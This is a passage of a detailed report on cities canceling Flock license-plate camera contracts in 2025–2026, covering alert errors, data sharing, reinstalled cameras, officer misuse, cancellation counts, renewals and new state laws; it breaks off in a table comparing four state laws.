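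The law firm's list comes from news reports and court records, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) provides better figures, from two months of alerts. Cameras in patrol cars helped police recover 337 stolen vehicles and make 74 arrests. In another 161 alerts, the camera had read the plate correctly but the car was not stolen. Police had about one such false alarm for every two cars they recovered. The cameras came from another company, Axon, so these numbers don't measure how well Flock's cameras read plates. But even a perfectly accurate plate reader would produce such alerts if the hot list was out of date.

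The inspector general wrote only that officers had investigated the 161 alerts and found the cars were not stolen, and warned that the department did not fully record what officers did after an alert. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* nevertheless counts all 161 as stops of innocent drivers. Los Angeles police blamed the alerts on other agencies and owners who were slow to clear plates from the lists.

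Oak Park, Illinois, had local figures before it canceled in August 2025. According to the Institute for Justice, police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the stops prompted by Flock alerts in a typical reporting period. The village's police oversight board found "no evidence whatsoever" that the cameras had played a meaningful role in any investigation there since 2022. The board, which did not run the program, judged the technology much more harshly than San Diego's police did.

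Requiring officers to check the plate would prevent many wrongful stops. Jalopnik lists six states that require this by law, including Virginia and Washington. California is not on the list, but Roseville, a city there, made the check its own policy.

### What sharing adds

A city could keep its cameras and turn off sharing. It would still get alerts for cars stolen elsewhere, because the FBI's national list of stolen vehicles does not depend on Flock's sharing settings. But it would lose access to other cities' cameras, which matters most when a suspect or victim has left the area, as in the trafficking case SeaTac's police chief described to his council.

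San Diego's contract bars outside agencies from searching its license-plate data, but they can ask the city's officers to run searches for them. In 2024 the officers ran 335 searches for other California agencies, by a count of the entries in the police department's annual report. Agencies within San Diego County requested 294 (88%). The department ran only two searches for police in another state, four for Homeland Security Investigations and six for Customs and Border Protection. It said none of the ten federal searches concerned immigration, and it has since stopped running searches for federal and out-of-state agencies.

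Outside police searched San Diego's cameras far more often when they did not have to ask. A wrong setting gave other California agencies access to the system for about three weeks after its launch. They ran nearly 13,000 searches that included its cameras, although no more than 41 cameras were working. Most of those officers were probably searching the whole state rather than looking for a car in San Diego. The small number of formal requests suggests that few outside investigators needed San Diego's data badly enough to ask for it. It could also mean that detectives missed leads because they had no reason to think a suspect had gone to San Diego.

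Police can also cooperate across city lines without a shared database. After Austin dropped Flock, its police were searching for three teenage suspects and asked surrounding agencies to look out for a car. A Flock camera in Manor, twelve miles away, spotted the car, and Manor police located it 38 minutes after Austin's request, according to the investor newsletter *Flock and the Future of Safety in American Cities*. Austin's police chief, Lisa Davis, said afterward that plate readers in her own city "could have helped." The case supports having cameras, but Austin benefited from Manor's through an ordinary police bulletin.

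Errors can cross state lines too. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked a car journalist for days and then detained him and his wife. Police in California had reported a plate with the characters 34 DTM as stolen, and the journalist's test car had those characters plus a small "10". *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an interview in which Thomas, of Flock, said the software looks for the listed characters and ignores any others because police often have only part of a plate number.

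None of these studies measures how much sharing data between agencies adds to the cameras' benefit. Mourtgos and Adams recorded when each agency got its first camera, not whether it joined National Lookup, so a council cannot use their 11% figure to estimate how much of the benefit it would keep with sharing turned off. A researcher could test this in California, where Flock disabled National Lookup in early 2025 while departments in most other states could still use it.

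## What happens after a city cancels: cameras, data and new vendors

Flock's cameras can keep running after a city council votes to drop the company, because Flock owns the equipment and runs the database. The contract determines when the city can leave and what it still owes.

The quickest way for a city to leave Flock is to end its contract early, if the contract allows it. Two Texas cities, Manvel and Midland, decided to give Flock 30 and 60 days' notice, according to the Institute for Justice. The agreement that Flock offered Berkeley, California, in March 2026 did not let the city cancel by giving notice. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board warned the council that the city could leave only if Flock went out of business, became insolvent, or committed a "material breach" and failed to fix it within 30 days. The agreement did not define a material breach. It also capped Flock's liability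 at the previous year's fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 per program, even if the city proved serious harm.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended its contract over a breach. After its council voted in October 2025 to pause its 16 cameras, Flock installed two more "without the City's awareness", according to *Cambridge ends contract for license plate cameras after ‘breach of trust’* (2025). Fort Collins, Colorado, considered the early termination penalties and canceled anyway, The Collegian reported. Aspen left partway through a two-year, $20,000 contract and had not paid the second $10,000, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Aspen Police Department scraps Flock cameras* (2026).

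Letting a contract expire avoids a dispute over early termination but can take much longer. In October 2026 the mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced that the city would not renew a contract that runs until July 2027. A city can turn its cameras off in the meantime, as Manitowoc, Wisconsin, did, though it may still have to pay for them.

A council or county board can also cut the funding, which helps when it does not control the contract. The sheriff of Dane County, Wisconsin, had signed a contract with Flock without a county board vote, using a $68,750 grant funded by Axon, another police technology company. *This Wisconsin City Ditched AI Surveillance Cameras* (Sabino, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the board had no say because the county paid nothing. In April 2026 the board voted 32-1 to stop funding the sheriff's contract, Bolts reported.

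### Bags over the cameras

Verona, a Dane County suburb with three Flock cameras, voted in November 2025 not to renew its contract, which lapsed in December. The cameras stayed up. Emails in 404 Media's *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment’* show that Flock told the city not to take them down, and that a Flock employee did not know whether the company could disable them remotely. A Flock work order listed the cameras for maintenance rather than removal. In January the city covered them with black plastic bags.

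*Verona has waited months for Flock cameras to come down* (Holmes, 2026) reported that Mayor Luke Diaz said he was "100% certain" the cameras had still been working. Flock insisted they were off, and Diaz later told Sabino there was no way to be sure. Flock blamed the confusion on Verona's decision to let the contract expire instead of canceling it midterm. That is a weak excuse, since an expiration date is easier to plan for than a sudden cancellation. Flock's sales staff also offered the city a new contract.

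Permit requirements delay some camera removals. Flagstaff, Arizona, said its cameras were turned off immediately after the council's vote in December 2025 and collected no data afterward. But Flock needed a permit to work beside the road and did not get it until late January, according to Flagscanner's *City of Flagstaff provides update on removal of Flock safety cameras* (2026).

Dayton, Ohio, put bags over all 72 of its fixed cameras in the spring of 2026. The police were unsure whether the cameras were still active, and the city did not know whether it could legally take them down, according to 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags*. The bags block the lenses without removing Flock's property.

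### Cameras left on or put back

Cleveland police kept using Flock cameras after the city's contract expired at the end of June 2026. A council committee had voted 3-1 against renewal two weeks earlier. A police sergeant told News 5 Cleveland that officers would keep using the cameras at least until the council met in mid-July (*Flock cameras are still on in Cleveland, even though the contract expired*). The council then voted 9-6 for a six-month extension, WYSU (2026) reported. Council member Michael Polensek said the city could not let the license-plate readers "go dark."

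Elsewhere, cameras came back after cities rejected them. Evanston, Illinois, said Flock removed its cameras and later reinstalled them without permission. A local newspaper found new data from the city in Flock's public records, which suggests the cameras were recording. Evanston sent a cease-and-desist letter and covered the cameras with bags, and Flock removed them for good in early 2026, according to Jalopnik's *Unsure With How To Cancel Service, City Officials Are Covering Flock Cameras*. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board wrote that in Eugene, Oregon, a resident told police that Flock had reactivated a camera they had ordered it to turn off.

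Police in Grass Valley, California, announced in August 2026 that they would stop using plate readers, and they took the cameras down themselves. Weeks later, residents saw a crew putting cameras back up, and officers disconnected at least two. According to CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*, Flock said its maintenance system had wrongly flagged the missing cameras as broken and ordered replacements. It said the city had removed the original cameras before Flock finished processing the cancellation. The police said they had sent termination notices by email and certified mail and received no reply.

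The city council in Dayton, Minnesota, voted against the cameras on August 25, and police learned of a Flock maintenance order on September 17. The city told Flock the next day not to do any work, but Flock reinstalled two cameras, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flock ignores Minnesota city’s orders not to reinstall AI surveillance cameras*. Residents noticed the cameras, and police took them down. According to TechSpot's *Flock can't seem to take no for an answer* (2026), the city administrator said that Flock had taken five days to acknowledge the cancellation and had said removal would take 60 days.

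In nearby Plymouth, the council voted on September 22 to end its contract. After hearing nothing from Flock for more than a week, the police chief had his staff unplug the cameras. *Flock Just Replaced a Camera My City Banned and Unplugged* (Feder, 2026) reports that a contractor replaced one of them on November 4, saying it was "broken". Feder is the journalist Plymouth police wrongly stopped that June, so he is not a neutral observer. But he photographed the work, and the chief confirmed that his department had not known about it. Flock had not commented when the article appeared.

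An automated repair system could explain all three cases, and is more likely than a deliberate plan to defy small cities. Even if that was the cause, Flock had not connected its cancellations to its repair orders, although Dayton had told it in writing or by phone to stop and it had known about the problem for roughly two months when its contractor arrived in Plymouth.

### What happens to the data

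After a camera stops recording, its last photographs should be deleted when the city's retention period ends. The default period is now seven days, down from 30, and a city can ask for faster deletion. South Windsor, Connecticut, voted in October 2026 to remove its cameras and delete its data.

Deleting a city's data does not erase copies that other agencies have already made. In Oxford, Ohio, 2,215 departments could see the city's data before it canceled its Flock contract in August 2026, according to WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest* (2026). Any of them could have saved search results to a case file, and Flock's logs would not record which ones did.

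Verona's log contained nearly 3,200 Border Patrol searches, about 16 times as many as Flock reported for CBP's whole 2025 pilot. Most or all of them also covered thousands of cameras elsewhere. Sabino reviewed the log data but does not give dates for the searches, so they may cover a different period from Flock's count.

Flock may also keep some data after a city leaves. The agreement it offered Berkeley said the city owned its data, but gave Flock a perpetual, irrevocable license to use "Anonymized Data" to develop its products. The agreement defined "Anonymized Data" as data without identifying details, under "commercially available standards". The Berkeley Police Accountability Board objected that plate scans with places and times are easy to trace to people. How easy this is depends on what Flock removes. If it replaced each plate with a permanent code, someone could identify many drivers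 from where their cars spend the night. That would be much harder if Flock kept only unlinked sightings.

The board also criticized a clause that would let Flock transfer the agreement to a company that acquired Flock, without Berkeley's consent. It warned that the buyer could receive years of plate scans. With a 30-day retention period, however, most scans would already have been deleted, and the buyer would get mainly recent photographs and search logs. If a city had canceled, Flock would have little of the city's data left to transfer except the anonymized data, but the city might have no say over who used that.

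A city can check whether a camera has power and watch for new entries in its public Flock data, as happened in Evanston, but it cannot inspect Flock's storage to confirm that data was deleted. The board therefore wanted Flock to delete everything when the contract ended, including the anonymized data, and to certify this in writing. The city would still have to take Flock's word, but a false certificate would give it stronger grounds to sue.

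### Cameras a city does not control

Canceling affects only the cameras in a city's own contract. When Columbus, Ohio, began covering its 65 cameras with bags in September 2026, dozens more in the area stayed in use by Ohio State University, the state transportation department and other local governments, according to WYSU's *Columbus begins covering up the city's 65 Flock cameras* (2026). Businesses and neighborhood associations also have their own contracts and can let police search their cameras' data.

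After Verona's three cameras came down, about 25 others remained in Dane County, many on major highways. Madison, the county's largest city, has no Flock system of its own and requires a public approval process before its police adopt surveillance technology. But the sheriff, the state capitol police and the university police had Flock cameras in or around the city. Sahan Journal (2026) reported that in Minnesota, the Anoka County sheriff signed a new one-year Flock contract while other local governments in the state were leaving.

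Still, each departure leaves police departments that use Flock with fewer cameras to search. Richmond's mayor called Flock "less useful" now that other governments had left, and Diaz hoped that Dane County's exit would persuade smaller towns to follow.

ICE has sources of plate data besides Flock. In 2018 it began paying for access to a commercial database run by Vigilant Solutions, which Motorola Solutions bought a year later. Much of that data came from cameras on private vehicles, such as those of repossession companies, so no city contract covered it. ICE records that the ACLU published in 2019 showed that more than 80 local police agencies had also agreed to share their plate data with ICE through Vigilant. Those records predate the dispute over Flock by six years, so they don't show what ICE can search today. The FBI has since sought access to plate readers nationwide, with Flock as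 a possible contractor, according to 404 Media reporting that Jalopnik cites.

### Denver replaces Flock with Axon

Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 renewal of the city's Flock contract in May 2025. Mayor Mike Johnston supported the cameras but had asked members to vote no until the city could address residents' concerns, The Denver Gazette reported. His administration then kept the cameras running without the council's approval, according to SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*.

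Johnston later negotiated another extension. It was free and did not need a council vote, so the council could not use its control over spending to stop the cameras. The mayor's office promised to keep federal agencies from accessing the data. Council member Sarah Parady told Denver7 that Johnston had negotiated "secretly" with Flock's chief executive and ignored his own task force.

Denver had by then limited sharing to Colorado agencies, which state law bars from civil immigration enforcement. A spokesperson for Johnston said the city knew of no case in which anyone had used its data for that purpose. But the limit works only if every Colorado agency follows the rules, and police in Loveland, Colorado, had shared their own data with the Border Patrol.

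Denver's contract with Flock ended on March 31, 2026. The city council had split 6-6 over a one-year contract with Axon, a company best known for Tasers and police body cameras. Council president Amanda Sandoval broke the tie in favor of the contract. Axon's 50 cameras would replace Flock's 110 after a gap of several weeks, according to the ACLU of Colorado. In October 2025 the city had also signed up for a free trial of Flock's drones that ran through August 2026, Westword reported. The drones can also read license plates.

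The Axon contract cost $150,000. According to Stop Flock's *Flock's Replacement Has Fewer Cameras and No National Database*, an anti-camera site's summary of local reporting, the contract provides for 21-day retention, city ownership of the data and no national database, and Axon promised to fight subpoenas in court. Some of these terms are a smaller change than they seem. Flock's Berkeley agreement also gave the city ownership of its data, and Flock's default retention period is now shorter than Denver's.

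Cleveland got similar protections without changing vendors. Its police disabled all searches by outside agencies, and the July extension cut off a regional intelligence center that had kept its access, Signal Cleveland reported. The table compares the two cities' protections against the main ways federal agents have obtained plate data.

| Route to the data | Denver, with Axon | Cleveland, with Flock |
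|---|---|---|
| A national search | No national database | Outside searches disabled |
| A legal demand to the vendor | Axon promises to fight subpoenas | Flock may disclose data only under a search warrant |
| A local officer who searches as a favor | Still possible | Still possible |

Denver's main gain is that Axon has no national database for someone to join by mistake. Cleveland's protection depends on a setting in Flock's software, and in Mountain View a wrong setting went unnoticed for a long time. Cleveland's wording on legal demands is stricter because it requires a search warrant, which a judge must approve, while immigration agencies can issue some subpoenas themselves. But neither contract can override a valid court order. Neither vendor can tell why a local officer is running a search, so state law or city policy has to ban searches for ICE, and supervisors have to check that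 officers comply.

Penalties can also make a contract's promises more credible. When Richmond, California, extended its contract, Flock agreed to pay the city $290,000 for unauthorized disclosures, according to Stop Flock's *Richmond Extends Flock Contract, Agrees to Turn Cameras Back On*. Under the agreement Flock offered Berkeley, that city could have recovered less than a third as much for one program. Shaker Heights, Ohio, won the right to end its contract without penalty if Flock breaks the new terms, Cleveland Scene reported.

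Some councils rejected narrower data sharing or another vendor's cameras. In Oxford, Ohio, one proposal would have cut the departments with access from 2,215 to those in the surrounding counties. The council instead voted 6-1 to cancel after residents said they trusted their own police but not every other department, according to WYSU's *Ohio cities take different approaches to Flock camera privacy concerns* (2026). Albany, California, voted against Motorola plate readers in September 2026, three days before its Flock contract expired. Englewood, a Denver suburb, canceled its Flock contract the same month and also turned down Axon's cameras.

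## February to November 2026: cancellations spread across the country

In February 2026, NPR reported that places including Flagstaff, Cambridge, Eugene and Santa Cruz, which it called liberal college towns, were leaving Flock. By October, the Institute for Justice's database also listed rural sheriffs in Virginia, county commissioners in Texas, and Bolivar, Missouri, which had banned plate readers. In November, San Diego, which had hundreds of cameras, voted to leave Flock.

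### The Ring partnership

In October 2025, Flock and Amazon's Ring announced a partnership that would connect Flock's software to Ring's Community Requests feature, so that police could more easily ask residents for video from their home cameras. Critics objected to the plan because of Flock's reported ties to federal agencies. The companies dropped it in February 2026, after a Super Bowl ad showed Ring cameras being used to search for a lost dog.

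The ad was for a different Ring feature, Search Party, and Flock told Gioino that it "didn't have anything to do with it." Both companies said they canceled the integration because it would take more time and resources than they expected. Ring added that the integration had never gone live and that no video had passed between the two services. The timing is a reason to doubt that explanation, though the work involved and the public reaction could both have contributed.

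Gioino linked the ad to the cities' cancellations, but the database shows no immediate effect. It lists seven cancellations for January, five for February and four for March. A campaign can take months to reach a council vote, so the ad may have had a delayed effect. By the time cancellations jumped in July, however, there were several other possible explanations.

### From five a month to nearly ninety

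The Institute for Justice listed 21 cancellations for 2025 and 263 for 2026, up to October 22.

| Month of 2026 | Cancellations | Running total since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7 | 28 |
| February | 5 | 33 |
| March | 4 | 37 |
| April | 7 | 44 |
| May | 8 | 52 |
| June | 5 | 57 |
| July | 22 | 79 |
| August | 86 | 165 |
| September | 89 | 254 |
| October 1–22 | 30 | 284 |

The council in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, approved a Flock contract in April and unanimously rescinded it a day later. Edmonds, Washington, canceled in May over federal access to license-plate data, and Woodburn, Oregon, canceled in June after an audit revealed that ICE had gained access.

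The law firm put its database online on August 26, so its staff may have caught a larger share of the cancellations that happened while they were looking. But a separate count by Secure Justice, Brian Hofer's privacy group, shows the same jump. The group recorded 90 departures in August, four times as many as in July, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The pace then seems to have slowed, from about three a day in September to 1.4 a day in October, though late additions could narrow the gap.

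The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* attributes the surge in cancellations to community protests and reports of abuse by police. State governments in Texas and Florida also restricted the cameras in late summer. Flock tightened its rules in August, but the town council in Barnstable, Massachusetts, still voted 7-3 to cancel in September because the new safeguards "fell short".

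Some officials discovered that their Flock systems could do more than they had thought. Kenneth Fitzgerald, the police chief in Bellingham, Massachusetts, had told residents that the town's system only read license plates. During a criminal investigation, his department learned that the system also included Free Form, an AI tool that searches video using plain-language descriptions. He announced that he would not renew the contract (Stieber, 2026, *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras*).

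Neighboring agencies sometimes canceled together. In September, five agencies in eastern Wisconsin, including the Winnebago County sheriff and the Fond du Lac police, issued a joint statement ending their contracts after they learned that their data had gone out of state.

Theft and vandalism also contributed to the cancellations. The sheriff of St. Louis County, Minnesota, decided not to renew after thieves took half the county's cameras, and the sheriff of King William County, Virginia, canceled after vandals damaged his. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that Langley said vandals were committing a felony and should take their concerns to their city council. Many residents were already taking their concerns to city councils by then.

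### Why the counts disagree

Several groups counted cancellations in 2026, and their totals ranged from about 23 to 284. Besides the Institute for Justice and Secure Justice, they included Ban Flock Cameras, a public information project whose figures Common Dreams published, and DeFlock, a camera-mapping site that OPB cited. The national ACLU's *How to Fight Deployment of Flock* (2026) gave its own figure. The Washington Examiner's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* gave the lowest number.

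| Who counted | Total | Period | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Justice | 284 | January 2025 to October 22, 2026 | Canceled or unrenewed contracts with any plate-reader company, without pauses or changes of vendor |
| Secure Justice, in TechSpot | 214, of which 165 in 2026 | 2021 to late August 2026 | Cities and counties that dropped Flock |
| DeFlock, in OPB | At least 100 | Up to August 2026 | Cancellations and switched-off cameras, from Flock or similar companies |
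| Ban Flock Cameras, in Common Dreams | 82, of which 39 in 2026 | August 2021 to May 2026 | Terminated Flock contracts |
| ACLU | More than 55 | The year to July 2026 | Localities that ended Flock contracts |
| Washington Examiner | About 23 | From January 2026 | City council votes to cancel, not renew, reject or deactivate |

The trackers' totals differ mostly because they cover different periods. A total from May or July leaves out the surge, and a total that starts in 2021 includes dozens of early departures that the Institute for Justice does not count. Over matching periods, the totals are much closer. For the first five months of 2026, Ban Flock Cameras lists 39 cancellations and the Institute for Justice lists 31. For January through August, Secure Justice lists 165 and the Institute for Justice 144. For July 2025 through June 2026, the Institute for Justice lists 55, almost exactly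 the ACLU's figure.

The law firm's stricter rules probably explain part of the remaining difference. The firm leaves out cities that switched to another company, such as Denver. Diaz reported for NPR in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026) that other cities were also switching. The firm also counts a pause only once it becomes permanent. In March, Gioino listed Windsor, Connecticut, among the places that had suspended or ended their contracts, but the firm added the town to its database only in July, when the town voted against renewal.

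The Washington Examiner's figure of 23 is harder to explain. Its headline refers to 23 states but its text refers to 23 city councils, and one may be a slip for the other. The Examiner included rejections and deactivations, which the law firm did not, but counting only council votes excludes the many decisions that sheriffs, police chiefs and mayors made themselves. The article is undated, but Breached.company had cited it by August 20. The law firm's list for 2026 reached 23 places at the end of April and 57 places in 27 states by the end of July, so if the article appeared in the summer, 23 states is more plausible than 23 city councils.

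The figure of 284 counts two places twice. Newburgh, New York, appears in both September and October for its vote to end its contract, and Newport, Kentucky, appears twice in July for the same pilot. Without those repeats, the database covers 282 places. It also omits some that seem to qualify, such as Plymouth and Dayton in Minnesota, whose councils voted to leave in September and August, respectively. San Diego voted after the last update. When WSB-TV's *Flock lays off 391 employees* (2026) gave the law firm's count as "more than 280" in December, the true number was almost certainly higher.

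The entries also differ in scale. El Paso, Texas, shut down 150 cameras, while a Michigan sheriff canceled a 90-day trial after one week. The database lists 15 entries as cancellations before deployment, including places that had no cameras installed yet, such as Lane County, Oregon, and places that were ending a pilot, such as Newport. Milwaukee County's entry covers only the cameras in its parks.

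### The reasons officials gave

The Institute for Justice briefly summarizes each entry but does not sort the entries by reason. The table below sorts those from the first three months of 2026 and from September and October by main stated reason, using only the summaries. Some entries could fit under two headings, so the smaller differences between headings mean little.

| Main reason in the summary | January–March | September–October 22 |
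|---|---|---|
| Federal or immigration access | 3 | 1 |
| Privacy, surveillance, data security or data sharing in general | 3 | 29 |
| Misuse by police | 0 | 4 |
| Cost | 1 | 7 |
| State orders or lost state funding | 0 | 9 |
| Public opposition or lost trust, with no specific ground | 3 | 29 |
| Another reason, or none | 6 | 40 |
| All entries | 16 | 119 |

The three early cases of federal or immigration access were in Lynnwood, Washington; South Tucson, Arizona; and Dutchtown, Missouri. The one later case was in Newburgh. Over the whole year to October 22, the summaries mention such access in five of the 36 entries through June and one of the 227 after that.

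These figures are minimums. Mountain View's summary mentions only "backlash", although the police there had found federal agencies in their logs. Residents who opposed sharing data with other states, or who distrusted the system, may have been thinking of ICE. Not all the entries are independent, since the joint statement in Wisconsin produced five and four Florida counties share one summary.

The decline is still too large to dismiss. The law firm almost never mentioned immigration in the later summaries, even though they tend to be longer. The searches made for ICE started the dispute and led some of the first cities to leave, but most local governments that canceled after June gave the public other reasons.

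Some of those reasons were practical. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut", and the sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, moved the camera money to deputies' salaries after residents objected. Officials in Maries County, Missouri, ended their contract after Flock's representatives missed a meeting.

### Conservative counties join

Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, a heavily Republican county near Fort Worth, voted in August to remove the cameras. Constable John Shirley covered them until someone could take them down. Shirley wrote on Facebook that "permanent, warrantless tracking doesn't belong in a free society," according to Stieber.

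His objection applies to any government agency, including his own. Many Texas and Florida officials support cooperation with ICE, so a search on its behalf would have been a weak argument for cancellation there. Conservatives could instead cite the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. No summary in the database from before July 2026 mentions the amendment or the Constitution, but eight later ones do. They include the summaries for Pinal County, Arizona; Palm Bay, Florida; and Bland, Campbell and Wythe counties in Virginia. The Wythe sheriff said his job was "not to choose between public safety and constitutional rights."

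Law enforcement agencies also began to announce cancellations themselves. A sheriff or police department did so in 37 of the 119 entries for September and October, while none of the summaries for January through March describes such an announcement. Some of these officials still valued the cameras but had failed to persuade residents. The police chief in Martinsville, Virginia, said that "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system". Others doubted the benefit. The sheriff of Bland County also cited a low recovery rate for stolen vehicles, even though the evidence in favor of plate readers is strongest for vehicle theft.

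Two Arizona cities, one leaning left and the other right, both ended their contracts on August 26, as Gioino reported in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (2026). Marlow, the ACLU lawyer, told The Washington Times that "opposition to government surveillance is nonpartisan" (quoted in Common Dreams). The ACLU's guide for local campaigners appeals to both sides by citing the searches for ICE and the abortion search in Texas alongside a federal agency's use of plate readers to identify people at a gun show. The guide does not date the gun show example or name the company whose readers the agency used, so the example concerns the technology rather than Flock in particular.

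### Officers who used the cameras to stalk

Reports of officers tracking people for personal reasons gave opponents another argument, one that did not depend on immigration. By October 2026, dozens of officers had been arrested, fired or forced to resign for abusing Flock's database, and many had used it to stalk people, according to reporting summarized in *Flock’s CEO says it has never dropped a police customer over abuse* (Constantin, 2026).

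In August, the Institute for Justice, a law firm, published a separate database of misuse covering plate readers of every brand. Common Dreams reported that it contained more than 100 documented cases. These include wrongful stops and other misconduct as well as stalking. The database does not measure how common such abuse is, because it can include only cases that somebody discovered and made public.

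In cities that had dealt with ICE's access, an officer could still use the cameras to follow a former partner. He already had a login, and keyword filters aimed at immigration searches would not stop him. Even if his department turned off all outside sharing, he could still search its own cameras, which would be enough if the person lived nearby.

The database entries for at least nine cancellations, all from July onward, mention actual or suspected misuse. Chesterton, Indiana, appointed a special prosecutor to investigate a former police corporal, and its council then voted unanimously to stop using the cameras. An audit in Chandler, Arizona, found misuse. The sheriff of St. Charles County, Missouri, stopped using the system after an "abnormal pattern of searches" was discovered. The entries for these three places don't mention stalking.

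Some cities acted because of what had happened elsewhere. Tempe, Arizona, found no misuse of its own system, and Mayor Corey Woods said the cameras had helped police. He removed them anyway because "the risk of misuse is too great", Stieber reported. Acting before there was a local case may have prevented harm, but Tempe also gave up a tool it considered useful.

Flock says its system helps catch such officers because it records every search, which is an advantage over a system that keeps no log. But the log only helps if someone reads it. Network audits no longer show names or plates, so it is mainly up to an officer's own department to notice that he keeps searching for his former wife's car.

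Langley acknowledged in October that Flock had not dropped any customer over abuse. At a technology conference, he said the company would "fire" a customer that knowingly broke the law, but most cases were more like "what if two officers out of fifty were caught?" His reluctance is understandable, since ending a whole department's access because of two officers would be a severe penalty. But it leaves the decision to end access with the department whose supervision failed, or with the council that pays for the cameras.

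He blamed part of the backlash on false information. He said an Illinois council member had canceled a contract over facial recognition, which Flock does not offer. Such mistakes may have influenced some votes, but Bellingham's chief canceled partly because of an existing AI feature that he had not known about.

### San Diego

Support for Flock on the San Diego City Council weakened through 2026, even though police had documented arrests, recovered cars and solved homicides in detail, and the city's contract already barred outside agencies from searching its data directly. In October, council member Stephen Whitburn withdrew his support, and on October 21 a council committee voted to end the city's use of Flock, though the full council still had to approve the decision (Bowen, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*, 2026).

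Then council members learned that the police department's internal affairs unit had used the plate readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim while investigating whether he had an inappropriate relationship with her. Two more members, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, changed sides. Both had voted for the technology in 2025, as Whitburn had. Campillo said the tracking "calls the entire program into question", according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026).

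The department replied that it had done nothing improper. It had used plate readers in six internal investigations, each into a specific allegation, and said its policy allowed this. Unlike the officers who stalked partners, these investigators were using the system for official work, to look into possible misconduct by a colleague. But they also tracked a member of the public who was herself a crime victim, and the two council members considered that reason enough to object.

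The San Diego City Council moved up its annual review of police surveillance from December. On November 16, it voted to withdraw permission for the plate readers (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*; McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*). The San Diego Union-Tribune gave the vote as 7-0, in an article that PANA republished as *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). Mayor Todd Gloria had announced three days earlier that he would not veto such a decision. The council also voted 5-2 to end permission for the city's "smart streetlights", but it kept dozens of other police surveillance tools.

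Limits on sharing could not have prevented the search that turned the last two members, because San Diego's own police had made it.

### Cities that renewed

On August 18, during the busiest weeks of the backlash, Oklahoma City's council voted 5-3 to renew its Flock contract. No resident at the meeting spoke in favor, and many asked Mayor David Holt to vote no. He voted yes without explaining why, and only one of the five supporters openly defended the contract (Smothers, *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*, 2026).

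The council added a detailed amendment to this renewal that, for the first time, placed strict rules on police access to the data. All three opponents voiced reservations about Flock even with those rules. Most members of the majority did not explain their votes. They may have judged that residents who did not attend the meeting wanted the cameras, or that police needed them, but the vote shows only that they considered Flock worth keeping under tighter control.

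Carrollton, Texas, voted on September 15 to keep its 82 cameras. Rivas Valenzuela reports that residents had objected to the cost and lack of transparency as well as the surveillance. The same month, nearby Plano switched off its cameras after the governor ordered state agencies to stop funding them.

Renewals like these get less attention than cancellations, and the trackers list only departures. Some contracts renew automatically unless the customer acts, so a city can stay with Flock without a vote that reporters might cover. The 282 places in the law firm's database are about 5% of the 5,000 to 6,000 communities that Flock claims. The comparison is inexact, but most of Flock's customers had clearly not left by October.

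In late August, Flock spokesperson Courtney Terlecki said that new city partnerships had "outpaced nonrenewals by approximately 10 to one" so far in 2026. TechSpot noted that the company did not disclose how many customers it had added, so nobody outside Flock can confirm the ratio.

The answer depends on what Flock means by a nonrenewal. The Institute for Justice lists 144 cancellations of every kind from January through August, but in only 34 of them did a customer let a contract expire or cut its funding. Most of the others ended their contracts early. The two readings give

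144 × 10 = 1,440 new cities, or

34 × 10 = 340 new cities.

The larger number is difficult to believe. Flock claimed 6,000 communities in October 2025 and "over 6,000" in July 2026, but 1,440 additions should have taken the total well past 7,000. With a gain of 340, the total could still be reported as "over 6,000." Flock's claim may therefore be accurate if it excludes cities that canceled early, but that would exclude most of the cities that canceled.

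Even on the narrower reading, a ratio of cities does not show whether Flock's network grew, because a new customer with five cameras would count as much as San Diego. Terlecki's figure also stops in August, before the 119 cancellations that the law firm recorded in September and October.

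## New laws, state orders and lawsuits in 2026

Lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced plate-reader bills in 2025, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted one, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025). In 2026 New Mexico, Washington, Oregon and Connecticut passed laws meant to keep plate data out of immigration enforcement. Indiana barred homeowners associations from installing plate readers, as The Indiana Citizen's *One Heartbeat Away* reports.

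### Four state laws

Washington State passed a law on license plate readers after the Border Patrol's searches there became public. Governor Bob Ferguson signed Senate Bill 6002 on March 30, and it took effect the same day. The Association of Washington Cities' *Automated license plate reader bill passes, takes effect immediately* (2026) gives two reasons for the law: concern that immigration agencies could get police data in violation of the Keep Washington Working Act, and the cost to cities of answering many public records requests.

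The table compares the four laws, based on the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1516* (2026), the New Mexico Legislature's *Driver Privacy and Safety Act* and, for Connecticut, an official summary in Chen's *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (2026).

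| | Washington | Oregon | Connecticut | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | March 30 | March 31 | October 1 | July 1 |
| Storage limit, with exceptions such as evidence | 21 days | 30 days | 21 days | None |
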